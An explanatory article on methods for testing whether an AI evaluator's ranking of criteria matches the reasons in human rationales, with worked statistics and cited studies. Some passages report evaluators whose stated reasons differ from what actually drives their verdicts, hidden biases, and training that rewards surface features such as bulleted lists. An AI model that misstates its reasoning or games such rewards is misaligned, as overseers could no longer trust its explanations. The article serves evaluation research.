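# Testing whether an AI evaluator ranks criteria as human rationales do

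## What the test compares

An AI evaluator is a language model that judges text written by another model or a person. It may score a single answer, choose the better of two, or rank several. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. They use AI evaluators because expert annotators are slow and expensive, and AI systems produce far more free text than experts could read. In medicine alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found 134 studies that used evaluators, with 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

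Researchers usually check an evaluator by counting how often its verdicts agree with human ones, but this doesn't show why the evaluator reached them. One way to study the reasons is to rank by importance the qualities people had in mind when they preferred an answer, obtain a similar ranking for the evaluator, and measure how well the two agree. The measure is usually Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho, both of which run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Most of the difficulty is in determining what the items in each ranking represent.

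### The verdict and the reason for it

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator as a function that takes an instruction and some content and returns a judgment and, optionally, an explanation. The instruction contains the original question, the form the judgment should take, and sometimes a list of criteria or a reference text. Each test case also includes a reference judgment, the *gold answer*, which is the verdict or answer that expert human annotators marked as correct. The scheme has no reference explanation to compare with the evaluator's, but a *human rationale*, the reason annotators give for the gold answer, can serve as one.

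Human rationales are scarcer than gold answers because someone has to write them. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of evaluators for which fifteen annotators compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. For each pair, the annotators picked a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice, about 30 words on average. A *criterion* is a quality on which people or models judge an answer, such as relevance or truthfulness.

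The order of the criteria often doesn't affect which response wins. A response that is more truthful, more relevant and more natural than the other wins whichever criterion matters most. Order can decide the winner only when annotators prefer one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another, which happened in 225 of the 2,205 pairs (10.2%). An evaluator could choose the response humans preferred in all the other pairs with any ranking of the criteria.

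*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an evaluator and a clinician reached the same verdict for different reasons. A chatbot had answered a question about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician marked the answer as incomplete because it didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The evaluator also marked it as incomplete, but its explanation listed other gaps: when to stop exercising and seek care (at painful contractions, for instance), and which conditions rule out weightlifting, such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The usual count compares only verdicts, so it would score the evaluator as correct here. In the paper's data, the two sets of reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts.

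The difference does no harm on that one answer. But if the explanation was accurate, the evaluator should pass a second answer that covers contractions and preeclampsia and still omits the falling weights, whereas the clinician would reject it. (Another clinician might well have raised the evaluator's points, which is a problem for any test that treats a single rationale as the answer key.) DeLucia and colleagues add that the explanation can itself do harm when software acts on it. A program that rewrites answers to meet the evaluator's complaints would add material on preeclampsia and leave the dangerous omission uncorrected.

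Reasons matter even more when the evaluator's judgments are used for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes answers, a second model scores them in place of people, and training shifts the first model towards whatever scores well. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a user who froze during a presentation. The evaluator correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but it does so because that reply has a bulleted list. Training on such judgments rewards bulleted lists whether or not the reply is kind.

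The same researchers compared two evaluators, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which agreed with a standard set of human preferences 74.1% and 74.7% of the time. They then used each evaluator to supervise the training of the same smaller model. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside benchmarks the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The evaluators' near-equal accuracy therefore did not predict the training results. RRM-32B had also given unsound reasons for its correct verdicts more often than Qwen3-14B. This is weak evidence that the unsound reasons caused the collapse, because the comparison covers only two evaluators, which also differ in size and training, and because the reference reasons came from a third model, Gemini-3-Pro, which either wrote them or condensed them from human comments.

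### Five criteria for a medical answer

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen alongside tablets for high blood pressure. A long answer explains, in three rather clumsy paragraphs, that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these tablets, and advises a word with a pharmacist first. A short answer states in one clear sentence that the combination is fine. The annotators choose the long answer, and their rationale ranks five criteria in this order of importance:

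- **A, accuracy:** the medical statements are true.
- **B, completeness:** nothing the patient needs to know is missing.
- **C, relevance:** the answer deals with the question the patient asked.
- **D, clarity:** the patient can follow it.
- **E, brevity:** it is no longer than it has to be.

The letters keep these meanings throughout, so the human order is always ABCDE, and any other order disagrees with the human rationale. The order matters in a minority of cases, including this example. The long answer is better on A and B and the short one is better on D and E, so an evaluator that ranks clarity and brevity highest will choose the short answer, which could hurt the patient.

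Li and colleagues sort the criteria in their medical studies into eight kinds, including factuality, completeness, relevance and presentation (which includes clarity and conciseness). In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, the evaluator rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria: clarity; helpfulness and relevance; accuracy; and completeness and conciseness. It then adds up the ratings, which gives the four criteria equal weight, so a rating two points higher on clarity can offset one two points lower on accuracy.

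*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighting criteria equally can favor a wrong answer. In its example, the wrong answer to a question about the capital of France gets a higher total than the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reported that evaluators given several criteria but no instructions on priority weighted them very unequally and almost ignored some. So an evaluator can rank criteria even without being given a ranking.

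### Three orders and two questions

"Order" can refer to three lists. The *rationale order* ranks the criteria by their importance in the human rationale. In the example, it is ABCDE.

The *stated order* is the ranking an evaluator gives when asked for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had evaluators list their reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict. Yang and colleagues took criteria in pairs, asked a model which mattered more for a given question, repeated each query with the two criteria swapped, and computed weights from the replies. Wang's evaluators were explaining a choice between two particular answers, whereas Yang's model saw only the question and the criteria, so its replies concern what ought to matter in any answer.

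The *revealed order* is the ranking that researchers infer from how an evaluator's verdicts change with each criterion. If an evaluator picks the short answer about ibuprofen, and keeps picking clear, brief, wrong answers over clumsy, correct ones, then D and E rank above A in its revealed order, whatever it writes about the importance of accuracy. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 evaluators compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. For each evaluator, they fitted the weights that best predicted its overall choices from its separate comparisons. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Cao and colleagues point out that such weights describe an evaluator's behaviour, "not its internal computation". Evaluators with different inner workings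 could have the same revealed order.

With three lists there are two questions to ask:

1. Does the evaluator's order match the human one?
2. Is the stated order true of the evaluator that states it?

The first question compares the order of criteria in human rationales with either the evaluator's stated order or its revealed order. The revealed order is better for predicting how the evaluator will treat new cases, but the stated order is much easier to get. The second question compares the evaluator's stated and revealed orders with each other, so it needs no human data.

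A good result on one question does not carry over to the other. Suppose the human rationale ranks the criteria ABCDE, and an evaluator gives that same order when asked, but its verdicts follow DEABC. Its stated order agrees perfectly with the human rationale but is false. This is plausible because a model trained on a lot of medical text can be expected to put accuracy first when asked. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) distinguishes explicit biases, such as openly favouring answers with citations even when the citations are fake, from implicit ones, which affect the verdict but are not mentioned in the evaluator's reasoning. A stated order would miss an implicit bias.

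Now imagine an evaluator that replies EDCBA and judges accordingly. It gives a true account of priorities that no clinician would accept. Mikhailov and colleagues found something in this direction: evaluators justified verdicts that went against human preferences with reasons that fitted those verdicts well. (A reason can fit a verdict without having produced it, so their finding does not settle whether the account was true.)

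An evaluator's stated and revealed orders can each partly match the human order but agree much less with each other. Suppose the human order is ABCDE, the stated order is BADCE, and the revealed order is ACBED. Five criteria make ten pairs, and each of the evaluator's lists reverses two of them relative to the human order. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by all pairs, so each list scores (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 against the human order. But the stated order reverses A with B and C with D, while the revealed order reverses B with C and D with E. The two lists disagree on four pairs, so tau between them is only 0.2. Someone who compared each list only with the human order and found 0.6 both times could easily assume that the evaluator describes itself well.

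### Ranking criteria and ranking answers

Most tau and rho figures reported for AI evaluators measure something other than how the evaluators rank criteria. For example, *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for evaluators of long research reports. The organisers collected sixteen reports on each of 40 questions. Human annotators provided the reference scores, starting from a model's draft scores on every criterion except readability. The winning team reached a rho of 0.7071 and a tau of 0.5592. These figures compare rankings of reports, so a high value means that the evaluator ranked the reports by quality much as the annotators did.

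The contest also had four criteria (comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability), and the results for each one show how well an evaluator ranked reports on that criterion. The winner's rho of 0.3978 for readability, for example, measures how well its evaluator sorted reports from more to less readable, not how much readability should count beside insight. The overall score could not measure priorities either, because the organisers combined the four criteria with fixed weights and applied the same weights to the annotators' scores and the evaluator's. This removed any difference in priorities among the four criteria before anyone computed a correlation.

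Other published correlations are also calculated across pieces of text, or sometimes across whole systems. Li and colleagues collected 13 medical studies that correlated evaluators' scores for texts with experts' scores, and the median correlation was 0.69. Wang and colleagues report a rho of 0.85 between two benchmarks' rankings of AI models.

An evaluator can match how people rank answers without matching how they rank criteria, and the reverse is also possible. If the accurate answers also happen to be the clear and complete ones, an evaluator may rank answers as people do even though it ranks the criteria in a quite different order. An evaluator with the human order ABCDE will still rank answers badly if it cannot tell which of them are accurate. Data from Cao and colleagues suggest that this second failure is a real possibility. When two evaluators chose different winners, they still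 agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons on single qualities, but on only 64.2% of those on factual accuracy.

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ranks criteria, using forms of Kendall's tau at two levels. The researchers started with thirteen qualities, such as length and coherence. For each quality that suited the task, they went through pairs of responses and computed a tau between having more of that quality and being the preferred response. Sorting the results gave one ranking of qualities for people and one for each model, and a second round of correlations compared those rankings. The items are therefore responses at the first level and criteria at the second. The best model, acting as an evaluator, reached a correlation of 0.822 with the human ranking. That human ranking is a revealed order, inferred from people's choices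 rather than from reasons they had written down, and a ranking based on the same people's rationales might have been different.

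## Turning human rationales into an ordered list of criteria

Annotators seldom write out a ranking. They write a sentence or two about the answers in front of them, and someone else has to work out an order of criteria. Suppose three annotators preferred the long answer about ibuprofen and gave these reasons:

1. "The short one ignores the blood pressure risk and never mentions a pharmacist. The long one also deals with the patient's own tablets."
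2. "It sends the patient to a pharmacist, and what it says is true."
3. "Clumsily written, but it's right about the tablets and it answers the question."

Getting from these comments to an order takes four steps: fix a list of criteria, assign each reason to one of them, check that a second person would assign the reasons in the same way, and work out the ranks. Many of the methods come from anthropology and public health, where researchers have long used *free listing*, which means asking people to list whatever comes to mind on a subject. (Whether the comments truthfully describe how the annotators chose is a separate problem.)

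### Coding the reasons

Researchers can choose the criteria in advance or build them from the comments. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* (Keddem, Barg and Frasso, 2021) recommends building them, in three rounds. Researchers first merge grammatical forms of the same word ("smell" and "smells"), then synonyms ("scent"), then words for similar concepts ("perfume", "deodorant"). In one project the paper describes, two people did the merging and a third reviewed the result.

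The list then has to stay fixed, because tau and rho compare two orders of the same items. But fixing it too early is risky, because annotators can refine their standards as they work. Dietz warns of this criteria drift in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

With the five criteria A to E, a coder might turn comment 1 into A, B, C (accuracy, completeness, relevance), comment 2 into B, A, and comment 3 into D, A, C. A second coder should do the same work without seeing the first one's codes. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

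kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned codes at random in their usual proportions. If they match on 85% of reasons and would match on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.75. In *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius*, two coders also reached a kappa of 0.75 on free lists, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94, and the first author settled their disagreements. In *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures*, a second person coded only 10% of the responses to save labour. The coders agreed on 85% of those, using 27 categories.

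High agreement shows that two people can apply the list consistently. They could still be applying a bad list.

### Where the ranks come from

The simplest way to get ranks is to ask annotators to order the five criteria by importance. This assumes that people know what matters to them and that they all mean the same thing by "important". One annotator might be thinking of medical answers in general, and another only of the choice just made. *Opportunities for Improved Chagas Disease Vector Control* avoided this kind of ambiguity. The study used free lists from Mexican villagers to pick twelve biting insects, then asked some people to rank them by how dangerous they were and others by how often they bit.

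Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007), in *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring an attribute's importance and found that they lacked validity. They attributed this to different methods measuring different dimensions of importance. Methods aimed at the same dimension did agree.

Direct ratings of criteria can differ greatly from the weights inferred from people's choices. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, physicians rated seven considerations directly and also chose between hypothetical options. Safety for the fetus received 15.63% of the total importance in the direct ratings, where all seven considerations fell between 12.63% and 15.76%, but 71.07% in the weights inferred from choices. Physicians could rate every consideration as fairly important, but choosing between options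 forced them to give something up. The order also changed. Prior experience with the medicine was fourth in the ratings and last in the choices, and tau between the two full orders works out at only 0.24.

Importance tiers are less work for the annotator. Dietz's annotators sort pieces of information into "must have" (an answer without it is unacceptable), "should have" and "avoid". They highlight text or write a note before a model rewords the note into a standard form, because people who see a machine's suggestion first tend to approve it. Dietz applies the tiers to single facts that an answer should contain, but they would work for criteria too. If A and B are "must have" and C, D and E are "should have", the tiers order six of the ten pairs and leave four tied. Using tiers means assuming that differences within a tier are too small to matter or too hard for annotators to judge.

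Researchers who have only the comments can rank criteria by order of mention, if they assume that people give their most important reason first. *AnthroTools* (Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane, 2017), a paper on software for analysing free lists, more cautiously treats early mention as a sign of "cognitive accessibility and/or importance". The difference is serious for rationales, because the first reason to come to mind may be the easiest one to explain. Explaining how ibuprofen weakens a particular blood pressure tablet takes a paragraph, so an annotator in a hurry may put it after a quick comment such as "clumsily written", or leave it out.

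Sousa, Soldati and colleagues (2016), in *Information Retrieval during Free Listing Is Biased by Memory*, tested the assumption in a village in north-eastern Brazil. They asked 96 residents which medicinal plants they knew, and six months later asked 86 of them to rank the plants they had named by importance. Plants that someone had used in the past year tended to come earlier in their list, with an average of 2.9 in the first half and 2.4 in the second. But when the researchers scored all 117 plants across the whole village, the scores from the free lists agreed closely with those from the importance rankings, with a rho of about 0.87 implied by the reported test statistic.

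The high correlation gives some support for free lists, but it partly reflects which plants people knew. Each resident ranked only the plants on their own list, so a plant that few people had mentioned was bound to score low both times. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the first item a person lists is the most important one to them.

Rationales also differ from free lists because they explain a choice between two particular things. In *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!*, Leisti, Vaahteranoksa and colleagues (2022) had people choose the better of two photographs and explain why. When the photographs differed a lot, people gave a smaller set of reasons and their attention converged on the most conspicuous difference. Basing the choice on a single reason was the most common strategy in all three experiments. If an annotator's only stated reason is a glaring error, we may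 therefore learn almost nothing about how they rank the other four criteria.

Frequency of mention counts how many annotators bring up each criterion, ignoring position. In the example, A gets three mentions, B and C two each, D one and E none. The method needs several annotators or several cases, and it assumes that people mention important things more often. What they mention also depends on how the answers differ. If both answers in most pairs are accurate, few annotators will cite accuracy, even if all of them would immediately reject an inaccurate answer.

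The largest count of this kind, in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025), illustrates the problem. It used 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' responses. The users had given no reasons, so the researchers had GPT-4o suggest possible reasons for each choice. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o merged into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons, and these covered more than 89% of the original preferences. Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, conciseness in 15.3% and relevance in 15.1%.

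If thoroughness counts as completeness, those shares give the order DBAEC. Its tau with ABCDE is 0, since five pairs match and five are reversed. The shares are weak evidence that Chatbot Arena users care more about clarity than about truth, because the prompt asked GPT-4o for the most likely "stylistic reason(s)" for each choice, which steers it away from accuracy. The mix of reasons also changed with the subject, with humour and engagement hardly appearing in questions about computer science but more common in the arts.

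### Smith's index

Smith's salience index, usually written S, combines order and frequency. If an annotator gives n reasons, the reason in position k scores (n + 1 − k)/n, so the first scores 1 and the last scores 1/n. A criterion's S is the sum of its scores divided by the number of annotators, with a score of 0 from anyone who didn't mention it. For the three comments the scores are:

| Criterion | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | S |
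|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accuracy | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.72 |
| B, completeness | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| C, relevance | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| D, clarity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| E, brevity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting order is ABDCE. Two annotators mentioned relevance (C) and only one mentioned clarity (D), but clarity ranks higher because annotator 3 opened with it. That annotator's concession, "Clumsily written, but it's right", means that accuracy outweighed clarity, but Smith's index treats it as evidence for the opposite order. A coder could leave concessions out, which would put relevance back above clarity, but this would also discard the best evidence in the data, since no other remark in the three comments weighs one criterion against another.

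The formula's details matter more for rationales than for long free lists. Keddem and colleagues print it without the "+ 1", which gives the last item on each list a score of 0. In the example, relevance would then score 0, the same as brevity, which nobody mentioned. An annotator who gave only one reason would contribute nothing to the scores.

The standard version also gives more influence to people who list more reasons. The scores from a list of n reasons add up to (n + 1)/2, so a list of five adds 3 points in total and a list of one adds 1. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* rescaled each person's scores to add up to 1. Doing the same here leaves the order unchanged but narrows the gap between A and B, to 0.39 against 0.33, because annotator 2's short comment now counts as much as any other.

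Coding can put two different reasons from one person under the same criterion. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's software can keep only the first mention, average the mentions' scores or add them up. Adding them can push one person's score above 1 and inflate S, so the researchers in the four-culture study of parents kept only first mentions.

S is also unstable with so few annotators. Major-Smith and Purzycki recommend resampling in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*. One method is to draw many groups of the same size from the original annotators, allowing repeats within a group, and recalculate S for each. Three annotators give 27 equally likely draws, and D scores higher than C in only 16 of them.

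### Making one list out of several

Suppose the same three annotators also rank all five criteria explicitly. Annotator 1 gives ABCDE, annotator 2 gives BACED, and annotator 3 gives ACDBE. Annotator 3 therefore ranks clarity third, despite having mentioned it first.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Annotator 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
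| Sum of ranks | 4 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Mean rank | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 4.67 |

Sorting by mean rank gives ABCDE. Another method is to choose the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements, meaning the total number of pairs that each annotator ranks the other way round. ABCDE also has the fewest, with 4 out of a possible 30. Five criteria have only 120 possible orders, so a computer can check them all instantly.

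The two methods can give different orders. If annotator 3 had answered CADEB, the mean ranks would give ACBDE, because that one last place for completeness would move it below relevance. The order with the fewest disagreements would still be ABCDE, since two of the three annotators put B above C and the method ignores how far apart they put them. Which method is better depends on whether the size of a gap in ranks is meaningful. In an explicit ranking of five items it may well not be, because an annotator has to put something last.

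Counting disagreements doesn't always produce a single best order. If three annotators rank three criteria as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and these three orders tie for the fewest disagreements. Mean rank doesn't break the tie, because all three criteria average 2.

The Chagas researchers also calculated a weighted mean rank using a consensus model, which gives more weight to people whose answers resemble everyone else's. This suits questions with a shared right answer, but it would be a poor choice if the only pharmacist among the annotators disagreed with the rest.

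All of these methods will usually produce an order even when the annotators agree on nothing, so it's worth measuring their agreement first. Kendall's W does this for any number of annotators. For m annotators and n criteria, add up the ranks each criterion received, subtract the average of those sums from each one, square the differences and add them to get Q. Then

W = 12Q / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all annotators give the same order and 0 if every criterion has the same sum. In the example the sums average 9, so Q = 25 + 4 + 1 + 9 + 25 = 64 and W = (12 × 64)/(9 × 120) = 0.71.

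W is easy to misread because random rankings give an average W of 1/m for m annotators, whereas their average correlation is about 0. Three annotators who ranked the criteria at random would therefore average a W of 0.33, which might be mistaken for weak consensus. The mean rho over all pairs of annotators is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). For the example this is 0.57, the mean of the three pairwise values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. A W of 0.7 corresponds to a mean rho of 0.55 with three annotators and 0.67 with ten.

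Even 0.71 is not strong evidence of agreement with only three people. The usual chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.07, although its p-values tend to be too high with so few annotators. The average also hides that most of the disagreement is between annotators 2 and 3. Their rho is only 0.2, mostly because one puts completeness first and the other fourth. If they are two clinicians with settled views, a single human order misrepresents at least one of them.

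### What a fixed list loses

Some reasons fit no criterion. If an annotator had added that the long answer "sounds as if it cares", none of the five letters would cover it. The coder can force it into the nearest one, drop it or put it under "other", but only "other" records how much the list misses. Vodrahalli and colleagues estimated this for their 21 categories. They showed 50 people pairs of responses, told them which one someone else had preferred, and asked them to pick likely reasons from five suggestions and "other reason(s)". People picked "other" 8.35% of the time, and the researchers concluded that their categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences. That reading is generous, because people who see five plausible reasons may settle for one of them. Leisti and colleagues also cite earlier findings that ready-made attributes can divert attention from what people would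 normally consider important. A fairer test would ask for the reason first and show the list afterwards.

Other reasons fit two criteria. Annotator 1 wrote that the short answer "ignores the blood pressure risk". The example counted this as accuracy, because calling the combination fine is false, but a second coder could reasonably count it as an omission. Annotator 1's list would then be B, B, C. If only the first B is kept, Smith's index rises from 0.56 to 0.67 for completeness and falls from 0.72 to 0.39 for accuracy, so this one coding decision swaps the top two criteria.

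Vodrahalli and colleagues told GPT-4o to flag combined preferences as errors instead of assigning them to a category, but it still assigned some. "Relevance and Accuracy" is listed as an example under relevance, and "Engagement with Humor" is under engagement even though humour has its own category. Merging can also make a category so broad that its name is no longer informative. Clarity contains 474 of the original preferences, including "Situational Awareness", compared with 28 for conciseness.

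A fixed list can also lose the direction of a criterion. A careless coder could file both "too long" and "too short" under brevity, making it look important to two annotators who want opposite things. Vodrahalli and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-4o phrase each preference as wanting more of something, which is why thoroughness and conciseness are separate categories. That works for length but not for every quality. Leisti and colleagues point out that viewers treat blur in a photograph as a defect or as an artistic effect depending on how they interpret the picture. It is safest to record beside each code whether the annotator wanted more or less of the quality and which answer the reason favoured. Recording the favoured answer would also have marked annotator 3's remark about clumsy writing as a concession.

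*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) does without a fixed list. Its evaluator generates new criteria for each programming task, compares two solutions on each one, and splits criteria that end in a tie into finer ones. To make the evaluator weigh criteria more as people do, the researchers compared its verdicts and explanations on a fifth of their data with the human votes and a rationale for each vote. A model then summarised the qualities that people cared about and the evaluator repeatedly missed, overrated or underrated, and the researchers added this summary to the evaluator's instructions.

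On 3,785 new comparisons, the evaluator's agreement with human votes rose from 60.4% to 66.3%. Much of the gain came from the summary. Adding it to the plain evaluator, with no separate criteria, raised agreement to 64.4%, and removing it from the full system lowered agreement to 62.2%.

But a model wrote the "human" rationales in *CriterAlign* by guessing the reasons for votes it was given, much as GPT-4o did for Vodrahalli and colleagues. The improvement shows that the summary helps an evaluator predict votes, but a wrong explanation of those votes could help just as much if it happened to favour the same solutions.

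## Inferring an evaluator's order of criteria from its verdicts

A single verdict is consistent with almost any order of criteria. An evaluator that picks a short answer about ibuprofen may prefer it because it is clear, because it is brief, or both. To infer the order, researchers need many verdicts and a way to separate the effects of the criteria. They can fit a statistical model to the verdicts, edit an answer on one criterion at a time and see whether the verdict changes, or count how often the preferred answer does better on each criterion.

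### Regressing verdicts on differences

For each pair of answers, researchers record +1 for a criterion if the first answer is better on it, −1 if the second is better, and 0 if neither is. They then look for the weights that best predict the verdicts. The usual model is logistic regression:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w_A d_A + w_B d_B + … + w_E d_E

Each d is a recorded difference, and each w is a weight to estimate. The constant b captures any bias unrelated to the criteria, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first.

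Suppose b is 0 and the weights for A to E are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.9. The long answer about ibuprofen, which comes first, is better on accuracy and completeness, worse on clarity and brevity, and level on relevance. So z = 0.6 + 0.4 − 1.5 − 0.9 = −1.4, and its chance of winning under the model is 20%. Sorting the weights from largest to smallest gives the revealed order DEABC.

Marketing researchers use the same idea, which they call conjoint analysis, to find out which product features, such as price or battery life, buyers care about more. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) traces the method's use in marketing to Green and Rao.

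Cao and colleagues used the method to fit weights for 19 of their 21 AI evaluators, leaving out two small models that picked the second answer about 80% of the time when comparing single qualities. They had each evaluator compare every pair of answers on each quality twice, swapping their order the second time, and kept a comparison only if both replies favoured the same answer. Each evaluator's weights were stable, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986 when fitted separately on two halves of the data. The average correlation between different evaluators' weights was only 0.609.

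Evaluators might get different weights because they see the answers differently, for example if they disagree about which one is clearer. To rule this out, the researchers refitted every evaluator's weights on one shared set of comparisons. The weights still differed, with an average correlation of 0.575, and the model predicted verdicts about as well as before (0.820 against 0.822). Two evaluators also chose different winners in 14.5% of cases where they agreed on every quality that both had judged consistently, with at least 20 such qualities per case.

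An evaluator's verdicts can become more accurate without its order of criteria improving. Cao and colleagues fitted a target set of weights to reference verdicts, then listed the six most heavily weighted qualities as criteria in the evaluators' instructions. All four evaluators became more accurate, and the weights of three moved towards the target. The fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 63.79% to 66.83% accuracy, but its weights moved further from the target.

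If a model predicts 82% of verdicts, some of its errors on the other 18% are probably due to noise, but some may occur because the model gives each criterion the same weight for every question. An evaluator could reasonably give brevity more weight when the user asks for a phone number than when they ask about drug interactions.

### Editing one criterion at a time

Regression relies on the differences the answers already have, but a researcher can also create a difference by editing an answer. For example, they could rewrite the long, clumsy answer about ibuprofen in clear sentences, leave the medical content alone, and ask for a new verdict. If the evaluator now prefers this answer, the added clarity was enough to change the verdict, unless the rewrite altered something else or the evaluator gives inconsistent verdicts even when the answers stay the same.

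*Style Outweighs Substance* reports an experiment of this kind on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an evaluator compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The researchers took the answers of the top-scoring model, spoiled all of them in one way, and measured how much of its score it lost:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
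| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The experiment is good evidence that sarcasm can ruin a score and that a factual error often doesn't. It's weaker evidence that the evaluator ranks tone far above accuracy, because the edits differ in size. The sarcastic version changes the tone of the whole answer, while the wrong version changes only one fact.

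The evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, may also have missed many of the errors. If an evaluator gives accuracy a lot of weight but can't detect false statements, this edit would change its verdicts as little as if it gave accuracy no weight. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by showing it the original and the altered answer and asking only which is more accurate.

It is also hard to change one criterion alone. GPT-4o-mini also compressed the answers, under instructions not to change or remove any factual claims, but shortening an answer as far as possible can easily remove explanations and examples. Some of the 63% may therefore be a penalty for lost completeness. A better experiment would use edits of several sizes for each criterion and compare those that people consider equally serious.

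### Counting which answer has more

Counting needs no fitted model. Take 100 pairs in which one answer is clearer than the other. Suppose the evaluator prefers the clearer answer in 70 pairs (concordant), prefers the less clear one in 20 (discordant) and calls 10 a tie. The *factor score* for clarity is

(concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant + tied) = (70 − 20) / 100 = 0.5

A score of 1 means the clearer answer always wins, and −1 means it always loses. Repeating the count for each criterion and sorting the scores gives the evaluator's order of criteria.

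In an earlier study, *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, among other data. When people preferred one summary, each quality found only in that summary scored a win over each quality found only in the other. Qualities found in both did not count. The researchers then estimated each quality's strength with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which a quality of strength p beats one of strength q with probability p/(p + q).

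If annotators prefer the long answer about ibuprofen, that one choice counts as four wins, because accuracy and completeness each beat clarity and brevity. Completeness gets as much credit as accuracy even if nobody noticed it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but say the model usually works well despite it. The method has one advantage over the factor score: it can find a preference for the middle of a range. It treats "short", "medium", "long" and "extra long" as separate players, so "medium" can rank first, whereas a factor score only measures whether longer answers tend to win.

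The most favoured qualities varied between tasks and kinds of text. The least favoured varied less, and belonged to summaries that were too brief, strayed from the main point or contained invented facts.

### PROFILE

In October 2024, Oh and colleagues extended this work to compare people with models. Their method, PROFILE, is the source of the factor score and the closest precedent for comparing an evaluator's order of criteria with a human one. They used thirteen criteria, which they called factors:

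- **How the text relates to the request or source:** whether it answers the question, how much of it is off the main focus, whether its intent and its formality match the source, how many of its facts the source doesn't support, how much of the source it covers, and how many new words it uses.
- **The text itself:** length, fluency, number of facts, additional helpful information, misinformation and coherence.

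Simple rules measured length and new words, and the existing scoring model UniEval measured fluency and coherence. GPT-4o measured the other nine criteria. In spot checks, it judged intent correctly in 43 of 50 cases and formality in 46, but only 70% of its decisions about misinformation in single facts were correct.

The human choices came from three public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, replies on a Reddit forum for academics, and answers from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers left out pairs that people had called a tie. They tested eight models both as evaluators, picking the better of two texts, and as writers, producing five texts meant to deserve scores from 1 to 5. For the written texts, the researchers treated the higher-scored text in each pair as the one the model preferred.

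Ten of the thirteen factors applied to summaries. These are some of their scores:

| Factor | People | GPT-4o judging | Mixtral judging | GPT-4o writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching intent | 0.596 | 0.626 | 0.120 | 0.142 |
| Matching formality | 0.594 | 0.770 | 0.038 | 0.169 |
| Number of facts | 0.328 | 0.362 | 0.073 | 0.844 |
| Coverage of the source | 0.274 | 0.339 | 0.055 | 0.779 |
| Length | 0.257 | 0.386 | 0.044 | 0.976 |
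| Coherence | 0.180 | 0.258 | 0.106 | 0.492 |
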